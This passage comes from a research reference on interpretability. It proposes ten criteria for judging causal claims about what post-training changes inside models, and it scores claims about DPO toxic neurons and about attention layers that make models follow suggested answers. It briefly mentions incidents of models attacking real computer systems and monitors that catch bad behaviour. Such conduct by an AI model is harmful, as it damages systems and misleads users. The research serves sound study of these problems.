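In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change of direction. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This also affects how long the CHIVE result will hold, because reading the transcript is a weaker baseline when it contains less of the reasoning. Another reason is that the team needs to find the root causes of incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems, and to anticipate how training will shape later models.

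Both of those goals involve causal claims, and the second involves claims about training. A developer needs a mechanism to know which training data to remove, though a pragmatist can do without one when the only question is whether a monitor catches bad behaviour.

### What strict standards cost

The strongest case against strict standards is that they can limit exploratory work. Suppose a team has 40 days of computing time and 20 candidate components, two of which matter. A quick patch takes one day and a full set of controls takes ten. If every candidate needs full controls from the start, the team can test only four and will find, on average, 0.4 of the two that matter. If it screens all 20 with quick patches first, it has 20 days left to run full controls on the two highest-ranked candidates, and it finds both components that matter if the screen ranked them highest.

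Training controls cost far more to run than patching experiments, and a university group may be unable to repeat a company's post-training even once. Requiring these controls for every paper would leave much of the research to a few companies.

The standard burdens researchers less if it depends on what a paper claims. Researchers can publish a list of differences after modest checks, provided they don't say that the differences explain the behaviour. Lin and Liu's exemption for non-causal papers works this way, as does the ladder. Nanda and colleagues also allow open-ended exploration, but they set a time limit and use a proxy task as a check at the end.

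### Ten criteria

The criteria below are this reference's own proposal. They apply to three of the claims in the politeness sentence, labelled "differs" (the difference claim), "carries the change" (the mediation claim) and "was caused by this training" (the training claim). The mediation and training claims can be true only if the difference claim is true, so they must also meet every criterion marked "all".

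| Criterion and question | Material to show | What counts as failure | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Claim type.** Which of the three claims does the paper make? | One sentence naming the checkpoints, the parts, the behaviour and the claim | The wording is stronger than the type of evidence allows | All |
| **2. Matched behavioural change.** Does the behaviour change on identical prompts? | Both scores and the difference, with an interval, for the same prompts, format and scoring | The change disappears when the inputs match | Carries |
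| **3. Sensitivity to weights.** Does the result depend on what the model learned? | The result after randomizing the weights it concerns | It stays more similar to the original than chance would make it for two unrelated models | All |
| **4. Invariance.** Does the method ignore changes that the model cancels out? | A comparison with a rotated copy that has the same outputs, or evidence of shared coordinates | The copy looks different and nobody has checked the coordinates | All |
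| **5. Noise floor.** Is the difference larger than the method's own error? | Each checkpoint compared with itself on different prompts | The difference between checkpoints is no larger | All |
| **6. Suitable null.** Does the finding appear where the claimed change is absent? | The same search on the base checkpoint and, for a training claim, on an unrelated fine-tune | The null gives a similar result, or the only null is a random network | All |
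| **7. Share of the change.** How much of the behavioural change does the part carry? | The share inserted into the base checkpoint and the share removed from the post-trained one | The paper gives one direction only, or the shares are too small for its wording | Carries |
| **8. Random-component controls.** Would other parts do as well? | The same intervention on many random sets of equal size | Random sets have a similar effect | Carries |
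| **9. Training control.** Would the part have changed anyway? | Matched runs from the same base checkpoint, with and without the suspected ingredient | The part changes as much without the ingredient | Caused |
| **10. Replication and reporting.** Does the finding hold again, and did the researchers report everything? | New prompts or runs, dated rules and all failed tests | The effect disappears, or the paper omits tests or writes the rules afterwards | All |

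The first criterion is based on work by Joshi and colleagues and by Lin and Liu. The measured behavioural shift and the placebo controls come from Ciaperoni and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of chat format with plain text shows why the prompts have to match. The weight test comes from Adebayo and colleagues. The invariance test builds on Kindermans and colleagues, who used shifted images, and extends their approach to the rotations and relabellings applied to transformers by Ashkboos and colleagues and by Sweeney.

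The noise floor draws on Méloux and colleagues' resampled circuits, and the choice of null draws on *The Dead Salmons*. The share of the change builds on Prakash and colleagues' swaps between checkpoints and on Yang and colleagues' percentages. Liao and colleagues show why both directions matter. *Mechanistic Validity* calls for controls with random components of the same size. The last criterion combines Bugaud's fixed predictions with Gupta and colleagues' list of unmet rules.

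#### How to apply them

A reviewer can mark each criterion as met, partly met, not met or not shown. "Not shown" is separate from "not met" because a missing control leaves a claim unresolved, while a failed control counts against it. Reviewers should follow Mechanistic Validity's weakest-link rule and not add the marks into a total, because an excellent noise floor can't make up for a missing training control.

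Some methods meet some of the criteria automatically. For example, a study that measures a neuron's activation directly meets the third criterion without an experiment, because the activation depends on the weights, but a study that uses a lens or a feature dictionary needs an experiment to meet it.

The seventh criterion sets no minimum share, because the share required depends on how the claim is worded. The claim "these neurons contribute" requires a share clearly above that of random neurons, while "these neurons explain the change" requires the neurons to account for most of the change. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, suggests a similar measure for circuits, modelled on the share of variance that a regression explains. It notes that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an interpretation is complete.

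Even with a narrow interval, a share measured with one kind of patch can be a poor guide to the share measured with another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a score from interventions as an estimate of an average over inputs and interventions, and gives it a statistical guarantee. Its experiments on GPT-2's John-and-Mary circuits also showed that the results are sensitive to which interventions the researcher samples.

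A paper needs the training control if it attributes a change to one ingredient of a training stage, such as the preferences or the rewards, or claims that a method generally produces the change. It doesn't need the control to attribute the change to the stage as a whole. Weights change only through training, so the stage must have caused any differences between the checkpoint it started from and the one it produced. Replicating a general claim also requires a second training run, while new prompts are enough for a claim about one released checkpoint.

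The table doesn't require Lin and Liu's separate section on assumptions, because testing an assumption is more informative than stating it. For example, the table replaces their assumption that the chosen parts account for every pathway with a measurement of the share those parts account for. It has no row for the assumption that a patch opens no dormant route, so reviewers should also ask for the whole-activation check when a paper patches along a single direction.

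Meeting all ten criteria wouldn't prove a mechanism. The criteria test whether a part matters, and answering Hu and colleagues' question about what it does requires further predictions. We also don't know how often two reviewers would agree on the marks. Asking for specific numbers should help, but Lin and Liu's coders had a written rubric too. Before any conference adopts such a table, two people should score the same 20 papers as a trial, which would take little effort.

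### Scoring two claims

The toxic-neuron claim is that DPO makes a model less toxic by lowering the activity of a few toxic neurons. The cue-following claim is that the final reinforcement learning stage makes two models more easily swayed by suggested answers by changing attention in six middle layers. The marks reflect all the published evidence described earlier, including later tests by other researchers.

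| Criterion | Toxic-neuron claim | Cue-following claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | Met: "carries the change" | Met: "carries the change" |
| 2. Matched behavioural change | Met: toxicity fell in four models | Met: the cue's effect rose in both models |
| 3. Sensitivity to weights | Met: direct measurement of activations | Met: direct measurement of attention |
| 4. Invariance | Met: a rotation doesn't affect neuron activations | Met: a rotation doesn't affect attention patterns |
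| 5. Noise floor | Not shown | Partly met: intervals, but no same-checkpoint comparison |
| 6. Suitable null | Partly met: base checkpoint only | Partly met: preceding checkpoint only |
| 7. Share of the change | Not met: 2.5% to 24% inserted, removal not measured | Met: 61% to 73%, in both directions |
| 8. Random-component controls | Not shown | Partly met: Tulu missed the preset rule and passed a revised one |
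| 9. Training control | Not shown | Not shown |
| 10. Replication and reporting | Not met: the share was below 17% in three other models | Partly met: two model families and a list of unmet rules, but one training run each |

#### The toxic neurons

Even the "differs" part of this claim is less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the 20 tokens that the model generated after each of 1,199 prompts. If each checkpoint wrote its own text, as their description suggests, the DPO model's toxic neurons could have been less active just because its text was less toxic. The neurons in the customer-service example became inactive for the same reason. Running both checkpoints on the same fixed set of texts would show whether the activations still differ when the text does not.

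The typical change was also small in some models. It ranged from 0.66% of a neuron's activation in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral. Without a noise floor, it is hard to tell whether a 0.66% shift in an individual neuron is meaningful.

If "by" means that the neurons account for most of the effect, the claim clearly fails the criterion on the share of the change. Yang and colleagues say that patching captures interactions between the toxic neurons and the others. But the patched model keeps the base model's other neurons, so the removal test is still needed.

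The evidence better supports the weaker claim that, in GPT-2 Medium, the 59 neurons whose output vectors favour openly toxic words matter far more than average to DPO's effect. They make up 0.06% of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons and would account for roughly that share of the effect if it were spread evenly, but patching them reproduced about 20% of it. Patching random sets of 59 neurons would show how unusual this is. In the three newer models, the neurons selected for toxic output vectors accounted for 2% or less of the effect.

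#### The middle layers

The evidence that the six layers carry the change is much better, though it is limited to suggested answers in multiple-choice questions. The study also tested the swap on two held-out kinds of cue. Three of the four combinations of model and cue showed a measurable difference between the checkpoints, and the swap moved 48% to 78% of that difference. But in the first run of that test, one set of random layers in Tulu moved 47%, so the evidence that these particular layers matter is weaker for the new cues.

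Gupta and colleagues also describe "reader" heads, which attend to the letter of the suggested answer, and "writer" heads, which pass its influence on to the output. They tested the route from readers to writers in only one model, Gemma-2-2B, where the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers. This supports the view that the writers matter, but not that they specifically receive the readers' output.

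Neither study shows which part of the training was responsible, and finding out would require new training runs. Anyone with the two GPT-2 checkpoints could fill most of the other gaps in the toxic-neuron claim without further training, by measuring the noise floor, patching random neurons and putting the base activations back into the DPO model.
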